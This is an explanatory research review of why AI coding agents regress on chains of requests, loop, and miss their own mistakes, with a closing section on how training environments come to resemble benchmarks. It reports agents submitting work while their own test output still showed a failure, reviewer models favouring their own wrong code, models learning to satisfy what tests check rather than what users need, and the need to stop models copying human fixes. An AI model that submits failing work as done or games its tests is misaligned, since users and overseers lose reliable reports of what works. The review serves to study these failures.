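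The output was correct, then wrong, then correct again, which is a complete alternation. The agent ran tests, but two of them checked for a requirement that no longer applied. When a requirement changes, someone has to update the old tests too, or later patches will tend to restore the old behaviour to pass them.

### Code quality and unnoticed mistakes

Agents might do badly on chains of requests because their earlier code is hard to extend, or because it contains unnoticed mistakes. BOBA-Bench separates these explanations by giving an agent the same next request with different starting code.

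To test the quality of the code, the researchers compared code written by the developers with code written by the agent, which had retried each request until it passed. Both versions passed all the tests so far. Across eleven models, success on the next request averaged about one point higher with the human code. Results for individual models ranged from 3.6 points in favour of the human code to 0.8 points in favour of the agent's. Agent code that had passed the tests was therefore nearly as good a base as human code. The comparison leaves out cases where the agent couldn't produce a correct version even with retries, and it doesn't measure whether people would find the code pleasant to maintain.

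An unnoticed mistake made much more difference. Not counting failures it inherited, GPT-6 Astra failed 28.5% of the requests that came right after an unnoticed mistake and 4.3% of those that came right after a success. Requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder, so the researchers also had the model attempt those same requests starting from the developers' correct code, and it failed 13.5% of them. About 15 points of the difference therefore came from the broken starting code and about 9 from the requests themselves.

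In the same comparison, Kimi K3's failure rate rose from 5.6% on correct code to 25.0% on its own broken code. Fable 5's rose from 13.1% to 21.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. An unnoticed mistake probably makes the next request fail about twice as often, but the effect varies a lot between models.

The mistakes also tend to persist. Of 12,401 tests that failed at some point in the agents' first attempts, only 27% passed again later, usually within one or two requests. Nearly all the rest were still failing at the end of the chain. An agent that starts a new conversation has no particular reason to reopen a finished request, and its new work may depend on the faulty behaviour.

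*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop in success with a mostly older group of seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It tested them on 100 chains of related bugs from 54 Python projects, nearly all of them three bugs long. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from code with the developers' fixes for the earlier ones, and 36.5% when they had to continue from their own code. Building on its own code, GPT-5.5 fixed 62.5% of the first bugs, 40.5% of the second and 28.2% of the third. When it started from the developers' code, its success rate rose along the chain, so the later bugs weren't harder in themselves.

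Of the failures on second and third bugs, 48% were on bugs that the same agent had fixed when it started from correct code. Where Jin and colleagues could trace the cause to a particular file, the earlier patch had done too little about nine times as often as it had changed too much. For example, an agent might repair the function named in a bug report but leave out related changes that the next repair needs. The most common result was that the agent broke working code when it tried the next repair. Chance may explain part of the 48%, since an agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in another. The correct starting code also included the developers' tests for the earlier bugs, which may have helped the agent.

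Some evidence suggests that visible tests help. In one version of the Amazon experiment, the agent could see and run the tests for earlier requests. Success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, no matter who had written the existing code. This supports the remedy in the hotel example, although the tests also revealed names and conventions that the next request assumed.

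### Why agents miss their own mistakes

The agents in BOBA-Bench ran tests on 97% of requests, but submissions made after a passing run failed the hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% compared with 8.6%). In 59% of silent misses, the agent's own run had passed cleanly.

The likely reason is that a misunderstanding of the request affects the test as well as the code. If an agent thinks every calendar day of a stay counts as a night, it will write patch 1 and then a test that expects four nights for 10 to 13 March. The test will pass even though the stay is three nights, because it only checks that the code does what the agent intended.

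In at least 43 of 300 sampled silent misses from earlier runs of five models, the agent's own output showed a test still failing in its last result, and the same test later failed in grading. Better tests alone would not have prevented these misses, because the agent already had the failing result and submitted anyway.

Asking another agent to review the work didn't solve the problem either. Each of the ten models reviewed 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones, and on average they judged 53% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. They also accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'.

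This was a hard test of reviewing. Every wrong implementation had already got past the agent that wrote it, so many of the obvious mistakes would have been caught by then. If some hidden tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the request, even a careful reviewer could not have known to look for it. The 53% means that a second agent, given the same request and code, is a poor substitute for an independent check on this kind of mistake, but not that models in general can recognise bad code only at chance level.

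### What outside feedback repairs

The researchers then gave the agents minimal outside feedback. After an agent failed a request, they sent it the same request in a fresh conversation and told it that external verification had failed, without describing the fault. The agent had one chance to repair the code before the next request.

Chain completion rose from 51% to 59% on average. Gains across the ten models ranged from 1 to 22 points, and three of them could be due to chance. Opus 5.5, the best model, went from 66.8% to 73.9% in this comparison. The share of newly failing tests that passed after the next request was 8% to 30% without the message and 28% to 60% with it.

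Repairs also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 percentage points, perhaps because an agent in a fresh conversation has to understand the code before it can fix it. This is a smaller version of the hotel problem, in which fixing one reported failure breaks something else.

In separate runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, the agent repaired its mistake about 30% of the time when told only that its code was rejected, and about 47% of the time when told which tests had failed. Matching that rate with bare rejections alone took about three rounds, and more than 40% of the mistakes remained even after eight. After a successful repair, the next request failed no more often, or only slightly more often, than on code that had been right all along. But the repaired mistakes were probably the easier ones, so this comparison may make repairs look more effective than they are.

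The researchers also sent false alarms, telling GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra that correct work had failed. As in Sutskever's story, both agents readily acted on the complaint and nearly always changed something. But the work still passed in more than 97% of cases, and they broke it in less than 2%, whereas an agent that simply gives in to complaints should break a lot of working code. The figures might be worse if the false complaint described a specific bug, since the agent would then have a particular wrong behaviour to aim for.

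### Attempts to count alternation directly

A regression is only half of Sutskever's pattern, in which a fault disappears and then returns. Few studies count these cases. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) comes closest. It examines models that write configuration files for cloud services. A program checked each file for security errors and reported them to the model, which had up to five rounds to repair them. The study covers 5,968 such sequences, but its models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, were already available in December 2024.

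In 28.5% of the sequences, at least one check changed result and then changed back. This figure includes checks that failed, passed and failed again, which is the pattern of a bug that comes back after a repair. It also includes checks that passed, failed and passed again, where the model broke something and then corrected it, which is much less worrying.

Regressions were less common than that, and most of the apparent ones came from the way they were counted. An inclusive count found regressions in 13.8% of sequences. But one check can apply to several parts of a file. If two storage areas pass an encryption check and a rewrite leaves one of them failing, the inclusive count includes a regression even though the other still passes. When Agyekum and Santos counted only checks that went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere, the rate fell to 3.3%. The true rate may be somewhat higher,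 because this strict count can miss real faults that affect only one part.

The 28.5% is hard to reconcile with either figure. Any oscillation between pass and fail includes a change from pass to fail, so if both counts used the same steps, oscillation could not be more common than regression. The oscillation count is the same under both definitions and must include changes that the regression counts leave out, such as those separated by a version the program couldn't check. The 3.3% is a better guide to clear-cut reversals between one version and the next, and the 28.5% should not be read as the share of repairs in which an old bug returned.

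The way the models edited seems to affect whether they caused regressions. Steps with a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 in other steps, and in 79% of the steps with a regression the model had added, removed or replaced whole blocks of the file. A model that rewrites a block to fix one error can easily lose a setting it added to fix another. In the hotel program, a model might rewrite the whole billing routine to correct the March bill and leave out the special case for day guests.

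In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) looked for "reimplementation loops", in which a named piece of code, such as a function, disappears from one version of a program and returns in a later one. They gave five models small, already tidy Java programs, and a simulated user asked the models to keep improving the structure over ten turns of one conversation. The user never named a fault or a goal.

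On 50 short algorithm programs, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.32 such loops per program. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each averaged 0.02, or about one loop in the whole set. Models more often removed something they had added themselves, averaging from 1.5 pieces per program for GPT-5.5 to 13.0 for GPT-5.4. A model can therefore go back and forth even when the whole conversation is available, but how often this happens depends heavily on the model.

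These loops are not necessarily bugs, since restoring a deleted function may do no harm. The best response to most of the requests was to leave the code alone, but agents did so in only 454 of 3,000 turns. On a set of larger student programs, Opus 4.8 still edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it indicated that no further change was needed. The experiment shows that agents readily change code when pressed, which could start a loop, but it doesn't test whether they restore a fault that a user has complained about.

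### Lack of ability or failure to check

Both contribute, but the evidence doesn't show exactly how much each does. Ability mattered a great deal among the agents in use when Sutskever spoke. *Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them on 404 bugs that required changes in several places. Repair rates ranged from 27% for Qwen Code to 93% for Claude Code. The stronger agents reduced the number of failing tests on average, while the weaker ones often added new failures. A weak agent may be unable to find a patch that satisfies two requirements at once.

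The models of 2026 can usually find such a patch, since they complete about 95% of single requests that start from correct code. The Amazon researchers conclude that the loss on chains comes from a failure of verification rather than a loss of ability, but their feedback experiment suggests that failing to notice mistakes is only part of the problem. Telling the agent only that it had made a mistake recovered about 8 of the 49 missing points. When two models were told which tests failed, they still left more than half of the mistakes unrepaired after one round.

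The user in Sutskever's story already does part of the checking. They run the program, notice the fault and describe it, which is much more helpful than "verification failed". But nobody checks that the earlier repair still works. Failure to check is therefore a plausible explanation for his story, because the second bug is usually easy to detect and a patch for both may be easy to write. Checking for the first bug again after each repair would immediately show if it had returned.

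Sutskever's example also takes place in one continuing chat, so the agent still has the earlier messages. BOBA-Bench starts a fresh conversation for every request, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke its own work in cleo partly because it no longer had the conversation containing the earlier requirement.

It is unclear how much continuing the same conversation helps. In ChainSWE, keeping the conversation from one bug to the next barely changed the average success rate, which was 36.9% with it and 36.5% without, although GPT-5.5 gained about 5 points. Earlier runs on the BOBA-Bench chains showed a larger difference. When one conversation continued through a whole chain, Fable 5 got every request right at its own step in 65.7% of chains, compared with 36.4% by a similar standard in fresh conversations. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 52.1% and 36.1%. The researchers warn against treating the two kinds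 of run as interchangeable, and at least some of the model settings differed, so the conversation may not explain the whole gap.

These results may differ because continuing a conversation helps an agent avoid breaking earlier work but does little to help it repair code that is already broken. The Amazon researchers took code with an unnoticed mistake and made the next request either in the same conversation or in a new one. The request failed at about the same rate both ways in two of three models, and slightly more often in the new conversation in the third. If this explanation is right, failure rates from new conversations overstate how often an agent would undo its own repair in a single chat.

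That makes Sutskever's example more puzzling, because the agent restores the bug even though the first complaint is still in the conversation. Lost information can't be the reason unless the conversation has grown too long for the model to use. The agent may be attending only to the latest complaint, or it may be repeating its earlier code because text already in a conversation makes similar text more probable.

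## Why a model repeats a step, and whether reinforcement learning makes this worse

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again with the longer text. Nothing in this procedure stops it from repeating something it has already written or done.

Sometimes a model repeats text. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave a small open model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, a competition problem about grouping twelve letters into two-letter words. The model counted the possible groupings correctly, then kept repeating that each word's letters are in alphabetical order and never got any further.

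It can also repeat a line of reasoning in slightly different words. On a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, the same model repeatedly made the same mistake, ran into a contradiction and started again.

An agent can repeat the same action. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that was counting clusters of online servers. It searched for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it found as visited, so every search returned the same server. Agents also alternate between two actions, and *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) counts this pattern as well as plain repetition.

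The two-bug exchange looks most like alternation, but the repetition is in the program's state. The model may use new words and a different edit each time, so an explanation of repeated text may not cover this case.

### When the easy step leads backwards

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on 60 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers ran the models at different temperatures. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely next token, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely tokens more often. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 tokens or words at least 20 times.

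| Model (B = billion parameters) | Responses that looped at temperature 0 (%) |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10 |
| QwQ-32B | 4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45 |

Larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family. The OpenThinker3 models were trained to imitate reasoning written by QwQ-32B, a practice called distillation, yet the smaller OpenThinker3 model looped in 30% of its responses and QwQ-32B in only 4%. Models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest third of problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest third. The Phi-4 models were an exception, apparently because they often solved an easy problem and then kept writing that they would now give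 the answer.

A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues looked for the cause in what the students had failed to learn. Their Proposition 3.1 shows how such a failure can produce a loop. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates the problem the other 30%. The correct step depends on which of five equally common situations the proof is in, and the student can't tell them apart.

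Training pushes the student to give high probability to whatever the teacher did. If q₀ is the probability the student gives to restating the problem, and q₁ to qₙ are the probabilities it gives to the n possible steps, training minimizes

−p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n)(log q₁ + … + log qₙ)

where p = 0.3, n = 5 and the student's probabilities add up to 1. The minimum is at q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n. Restating keeps its full 0.3 because it is the same action in every situation. The remaining 0.7 has to be divided among five steps, which leaves 0.14 for each. A student that always takes the likeliest step will therefore restate the problem, even though the teacher preferred to move on by more than two to one. Restating brings it back to the same point, where it makes the same choice again. If only two steps were indistinguishable, each would get 0.35 and the student would move on, perhaps wrongly.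 With three or more, it goes round in a circle.

To see whether a real network behaves this way, Pipis and colleagues trained a small one, with about 85 million parameters, on walks through a maze. From the start, the walker reaches a junction with five paths, only one of which leads to the goal. In the training examples, it moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. At temperature 0, the trained network often went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of attempts, whereas picking a path at random would have reached it in 20%. With shorter paths, the correct one was easier to learn and the loops almost disappeared.

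The same thing seems to happen in a real model working on the letter-grouping problem. The researchers cut the student's text just before its final loop and had the student and the teacher each continue it 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's contained a useful insight. This is only one example, though, and nobody can list every step a real model could take or say which of them it confuses.

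### Persistent preferences and growing confidence

Loops can arise even when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the maze, the walker in the training examples chose among the five paths at random and returned to the start after a wrong one. A model that learned this perfectly would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained network's probabilities were slightly off, and the errors tended to persist from one visit to the next, so it ranked the same path highest on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. At temperature 0 it therefore kept returning to the same dead ends and reached the goal in 44% of attempts.

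Copying can't fully explain why the network repeated its earlier choice, because its second-ranked option, which it never took at temperature 0, also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits. The problem about numbers divisible by 22 looks similar, since the model restarted its argument and went wrong at the same place. Training can remove this kind of loop. When trained on walks that slightly favoured paths the walker had not yet tried, the network never revisited a path at temperature 0 and always reached the goal.

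The longer a loop runs, the more likely it tends to be to continue. In both of the OpenThinker3 examples, the probability of the most likely next token rose towards 1 as the repetition went on. This may be because some pre-training text repeats the same passage many times, which teaches a model that a repeated passage will probably continue. In the maze, making one training example in a thousand an endless loop was enough to produce this effect. The network behaved almost normally at first, but after returning to the start several times, it became nearly certain to return again.

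### Why a higher temperature is only a partial remedy

Developers often advise users to run reasoning models at a fairly high temperature, and looping did largely disappear at those temperatures. The added randomness lets a model escape a loop, but it doesn't correct what the model has failed to learn. In the proof example, a student that samples from its unmodified probabilities will take the right step on about one visit in seven and eventually get through, while the perfect student takes it on seven visits in ten.

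In a version of the maze where the training walks included some wrong turns, the network at temperature 1 took 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner, and reached the goal within the permitted length in 72% of attempts. When the network's only fault was a slight preference among equally good paths, temperature 1 almost completely fixed the problem, and the network's walks were as short as a perfect learner's.

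All of this concerns open models from 2025 doing competition mathematics, not acting as agents, and often run at a temperature their developers advise against. There is some evidence that randomness reduces looping in agents too. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* tested agents built on diffusion language models, a less common type, and found more repeated actions at the lower temperature in 21 of 24 comparisons. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), an agent trying to open a mechanical puzzle looped less when its observations were noisier. Success was lower where loops were more common (a correlation of −0.69).

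Newer models still repeat text. *Jais 3* (2026) describes a family of Arabic-centred models, with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, that had an added training stage to counter "doom loops", in which a model repeats a passage until it reaches its length limit. The paper notes that one such response can stall an agent's whole task. Such repetition seems to be rare in the strongest models. According to *Answer Thrashing*, a third party's summary of a system card for Claude models, a model sometimes kept writing a number it had already recognised as wrong, but this happened in only about 0.01% of transcripts, and the model usually recovered.

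### What an agent's own record does to its next step

An agent's mistakes stay in the text it reads before each new step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether this causes more mistakes. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then replaced a chosen share of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones and checked whether it still did the next addition correctly, starting from whatever total it had last given.

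Sinha and colleagues found that very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was fully correct. The models did worse as the researchers inserted more errors into the history, and increasing model size didn't prevent this. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. A model that has learned to continue text with whatever is most likely to come next will tend to continue a text full of errors with another error.

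Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected by earlier mistakes, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They had learned to reason this way through reinforcement learning, which Sinha and colleagues suggest may have made them try to succeed at the task rather than produce a likely continuation. Their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, so another possibility is that they worked out each turn from scratch.

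Adding numbers is very different from real agent work, so the researchers also read other researchers' descriptions of failed agent attempts. They estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because an agent that repeats a mistake may be influenced by the earlier mistakes in its record, or may not know what else to do.

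Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that six small models became more likely to choose a tool call after it had failed. The software around an agent normally adds the failed call and its error message to the text the model reads, on the assumption that this will help the model avoid the same call next time. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it.

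To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't reveal whether the call had worked. The effect was still 83% as large. Most of the harm therefore came from having the call's exact wording in the text, where the model could copy it, and not from misreading the error. Telling the model not to repeat the call didn't help, but replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the copying effect was smaller in larger models, so these figures can't be applied to a leading model of late 2026.

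Results from Chen and colleagues seem to contradict this. At 300 points where an agent based on Qwen3-8B was about to act, they deleted its latest completed call and the result from the record. The agent then repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was intact.

The two experiments differ in where the action came from. Gumaan constructed the failing calls, which the models would probably not have chosen unprompted, so seeing a call made them more likely to repeat it. Chen and colleagues used calls that the agent had chosen itself. Deleting the record of a call put the agent back in roughly the situation that had led to it, and the agent often made the same choice again. Gumaan also found that deleting the failed attempt and retrying multiplied exact repeats by 2.6. An agent needs to know what it has tried, but the exact text of a failed attempt can be a poor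 way to remind it.

### Loops in agents that act through tools

When an agent's history becomes too long, its software often replaces the older steps with a summary. On CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls, Qwen3-8B repeated at least one call and got the same result in 29.0% of tasks when it had its full history, and in 57.3% when it had summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, looped less than Qwen3-8B when both had their full history, but summaries nearly tripled its rate of looping.

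A model can also repeat a step when it still has a record of it. In a quarter of the runs with summaries, Qwen3-8B repeated a call that still appeared word for word in its text. Even when the summaries listed every past action, the loop rate was between 52% and 63%. The agent had the information but didn't use it, much as the model in the two-bug exchange still has the first complaint in its text.

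An agent can also choose well in a single step and still repeat itself over many steps. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) reports that the model Jev-1.13.0 picked the right tool in all 200 cases of a one-step test. In longer tasks, it took the same action in the same state at least three times in 44 of 134 ALFWorld tasks and 51 of 100 cooking tasks. It failed most of the tasks in which this happened.

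Loops and failure go together, but loops don't necessarily cause the failure. With summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of runs with a loop and 12% of runs without one, but harder tasks probably produce more of both loops and failures. A better test is to remove the loops and see whether success rises. Chen and colleagues trained the Qwen3 models to prefer the action that had eventually got them out of a loop over the one they had been repeating. This reduced Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate only rose from 25.1% to 25.9%. The 14-billion and 32-billion versions gained more, about 7 percentage points each. Looping was mostly a sign that the smallest model was stuck, while the larger ones could sometimes finish once they stopped wasting steps.

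### Ready agreement with the user

In Sutskever's story, the model answers each complaint with "you're so right". The user is right both times, and a careful programmer would also agree that there is a bug, so the reply is not clear evidence that an eagerness to please is part of the problem.

Agreeing with the user could also do harm less directly. If the user complains that a March guest has to pay for four nights, an agent may accept that its whole last patch was a mistake and so undo it, including the part that correctly charged day guests for one night.

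There is little evidence for this. The false alarms in the Amazon study led to many needless edits, but those edits seldom broke correct work. The models of 2025 may have been worse. A direct test would be to report the second bug once in neutral terms and once as a reproach, and count how often the first bug comes back in each case.

### One score for every step

Sutskever's suggestion that reinforcement learning makes models "single-minded" came without a mechanism, but the way this training assigns credit offers a candidate. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts a task several times and each attempt gets a score R. As Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, set out, every token in an attempt then receives the same value:

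(R − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose an agent tries to repair the hotel program eight times and succeeds twice, scoring 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Every token in a successful attempt gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and every token in a failed one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If the agent opened the same file three times before making a correct repair, the two needless openings also get +1.73, and training makes them more likely.

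But the agent probably reopened files in its failed attempts too. If it did so once in each of the eight attempts, and the attempts are equally long, the two rewards of 1.73 and the six penalties of 0.58 cancel out. Training encourages reopening a file overall only if it happens disproportionately in successful attempts, whether by luck or because it accompanies something useful. Since loops are more common in failed attempts, scoring by outcome should discourage them on average.

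One result from Chen and colleagues supports this. When they trained Qwen3-8B on pairs of attempts ranked only by whether the task succeeded, its loop rate fell from 57.3% to 34.7%. This was preference training rather than reinforcement learning, but it used the same kind of information about outcomes.

Reinforcement learning corrects looping least when an agent loops and fails in all eight attempts, because every score then equals the mean and the attempts provide no signal from the task. Training also needs many attempts to distinguish a useless step in the middle of a long success from the useful steps around it.

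### What a value function would change

A value function estimates, partway through an attempt, how well the attempt is likely to end. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever gives the example of a chess player who loses a piece and knows at once, without finishing the game, that something went wrong. With a value function, a model that has spent a thousand steps on an unpromising approach to a proof could learn immediately that it should not have taken that approach. Reopening a file would earn no credit if it didn't change the estimated chance of success.

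Patel objected that such estimates may be hard to learn, especially in coding, where a programmer often starts with a wrong idea, goes back and changes something. Sutskever replied that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning, and that he fully expected value functions to be used. But he expects them mainly to make reinforcement learning more efficient, and does not present them as a cure for weak generalization. He thinks anything that can be done with a value function can also be done without one, "just more slowly".

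The experiments in *RAGEN* fit this modest expectation. Wang and colleagues trained small agents on simple games, with and without a critic (a learned value function). In two of the games, training eventually collapsed either way, but later with the critic. In a third, where chance made positions hard to evaluate, training was more stable without the critic.

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a related approach, scoring individual steps, and measured how often Qwen3-8B looped on AIME problems. The rate was 56.8% before reinforcement learning, 48.1% after training with an existing rubric-based reward, and 26.5% after training with step-wise rewards. The paper defined loops broadly, including any response with more than 20 self-correction phrases. The average number of these phrases rose from 0.9 before training to 25.4 with the existing reward and 14.8 with the step-wise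 one. Reinforcement learning may therefore have reduced repeated text while making the model go back over the same reasoning more often.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model does?

"Narrowly focused" could also mean that a trained model has fewer responses to choose from, which might promote loops. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one action behaves much like a model at low temperature, and if that action is wrong, it is unlikely to try another.

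*RAGEN* reports the clearest case of narrowing, in models of only half a billion parameters. Early in training, the agents reasoned about their games in varied ways. Later they repeated the same fixed phrases, and in some games their performance collapsed. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. The repetition is from one attempt to the next, so an agent could show it without repeating a step within an attempt.

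In a follow-up, *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found a problem closer to Sutskever's "unaware": reasoning can vary in its wording and still ignore the task. An agent might respond to every bug report with a differently phrased plan to check the edge cases and adjust the result, regardless of the bug. They measured this by checking whether a piece of reasoning fits its own task better than other tasks. This measure correlated positively with final performance (0.39), while the usual measures of variety had slightly negative correlations.

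The problem arises when nearly all attempts at a task get the same score. The score then gives training almost no direction, but the parts of the procedure that keep the model close to its starting point and its wording varied still act on it in the same way for every task. Training mainly on tasks with mixed results reduced the problem. Reasoning that doesn't depend on the task would explain a patch that fails to meet an earlier requirement, but the experiments didn't test that.

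Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Pass@k scores, which measure how often a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts, can help settle this. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more reliable, the original model should catch up with the trained one when both get many attempts. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that the original model did catch up, and that it overtook the trained model when k was large. Others replied that longer training does add new abilities.

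*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports a mixture of the two. Short training mostly taught a model to present its answers in the required format. Another 2,000 steps raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, a modest but real gain in reasoning. The study also identified 29 school mathematics problems that a small model solved only after training, and gave the untrained model 64 attempts at each. It concluded that training had mainly raised the probability of solutions the model could already produce. This is a useful kind of narrowing, but it provides little evidence about loops.

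### Reinforcement learning and loops in agents

The AIME results in the table suggest that reinforcement learning is not the main cause of loops. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned by imitation, looped in 37% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, a model of the same size whose developers relied on reinforcement learning, looped in 4%. The two models differ in other ways, which may explain some of the gap. Phi-4-reasoning and Phi-4-reasoning-plus are a closer match, because the second is the first with a little reinforcement learning added, and they looped at almost the same rate (43% and 45%). The Jais 3 developers found and treated doom loops before their reinforcement learning stage began.

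Pipis and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning could still produce loops through the mechanism they describe. Reinforcement learning is roughly like training a model on the best of several of its own attempts. Those attempts are better than its usual work, so the model may fail to learn their hardest steps. This is a reason to expect that reinforcement learning won't remove every loop, but it isn't evidence that the training adds loops.

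Reinforcement learning can also reduce loops. When Chen and colleagues penalized every repeated call during training, Qwen3-8B's loop rate fell from 57.3% to 15.0%. The effect depends on what the score rewards. A score based only on the final result penalizes a repeated step only when it coincides with failure.

The single-mindedness hypothesis therefore has some support as a description of how training can go wrong, mostly from small models in simple games. It is a weak explanation of loops in agents, and it remains untested for the two-bug exchange. To test it, researchers would need to give the same coding agent the same sequence of complaints before and after reinforcement learning, and count how often each version restores a bug it had removed. The more general causes of repetition, hard-to-learn steps and text that makes its own repetition more likely, don't depend on reinforcement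 learning.

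## How training environments come to resemble the evaluations

Sutskever also suggested that companies model their training environments on the benchmarks without quite meaning to. This would be easy, because the same task can often be used for either training or evaluation.

### From a bug report to a practice task

An environment maker can build a practice task the same way as a SWE-bench task, from a past fix that came with tests, such as the fix for the hotel's month-end bug. The maker puts the program as it was before the fix in a container, a sealed copy of an operating system with everything the program needs, and adds tools to read, edit and run the code.

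For training, the maker must also filter tasks by difficulty, since the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt gets the same score. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI laboratories for Epoch AI's newsletter around the start of 2026. Several said that a model should pass a new task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the model passes about 70% of the time, the laboratory might replace the task with a harder one.

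The maker also has to prevent cheating. For example, if the container includes later versions of the program, the model can look up the fix a human wrote and copy it. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to such cheating as a key sign of quality, and one said achieving it takes many rounds of checking.

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A replica of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000, but one replica may support hundreds of tasks. Mechanize estimated that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so a faulty task can waste more money on computing than the lab saved by buying a cheap one.

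Stephen Yang notes in the Mechanize discussion that researchers can instead use the finished package as an evaluation, choosing between training methods by their scores on it. *RL Environments at Scale* (Brown, 2025) presents it as an advantage that one environment can be used for evaluation, synthetic data and training.

Some companies produce both training material and evaluations. Mercor, which sells training environments, also produced the benchmark OWE-Bench. SemiAnalysis reports that Scale AI still makes evaluations and has some contracts to supply laboratories with data. A company that makes both will probably use similar methods for each, though this doesn't mean the benchmarks' own tasks end up in training.

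### Where a benchmark can influence training

Suppose a laboratory wants its next model to do well on SWE-bench but never trains on the benchmark's tasks. The benchmark can still affect which tasks the laboratory trains the model on, how it formats and grades them, which tools it provides, and which version of the model it keeps.

The choice of domain is the least suspicious of these, because a lab that buys coding tasks to raise its coding score is also training for something customers want. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs focus on work that is both valuable and quantifiable. Mathematics and coding came first for that reason, and office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, was growing quickly.

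The laboratory also chooses the form of the tasks. It could have the model spend a week finding out what the hotel's staff need, or give it a short bug report with one expected result. Mechanize's chief technology officer, Ege Erdil, says that most early software environments consisted of very specific instructions, and that makers could often take both the code and the tests from public repositories. Prime Intellect, which runs a hub for sharing environments, has publicly offered bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks. This is direct evidence that some environment makers are encouraged to imitate benchmarks, but it doesn't show what the leading laboratories do.

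Erdil says that models have trained on many tasks with overly strict tests, such as one that finds a new text box by an internal label the task never mentions. The models therefore learn to guess what the tests will check and neglect everything else.

As an example of the result, he describes a model that builds a pop-up window the user can type in. An automatic test opens the window, enters some text and saves it successfully. But if a user selects the text by dragging the mouse and lets go outside the window, the window closes and the text is lost. Few programmers would write a test for that, so the model has had little practice at getting it right.

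This could explain part of METR's result that maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Contamination is a poor explanation, because a model that remembered the human fix should have satisfied the maintainers too. But a model could also write patches that maintainers would reject because it doesn't know a project's conventions. Erdil is reporting observations rather than an experiment, and his company sells environments, so it benefits if labs distrust tasks scraped from the web.

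Epoch AI found that the software around a model affects its SWE-bench Verified score as much as the model's ability does. A model that has practised with the benchmark's commands for searching and editing should have an advantage. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.5 scored 21.8 on one task with the Codex software and 42.8 with OpenCode. These were single runs, though, and another model's scores on a different task ranged from 32.8 to 90.5 with the same software, so chance could account for the difference.

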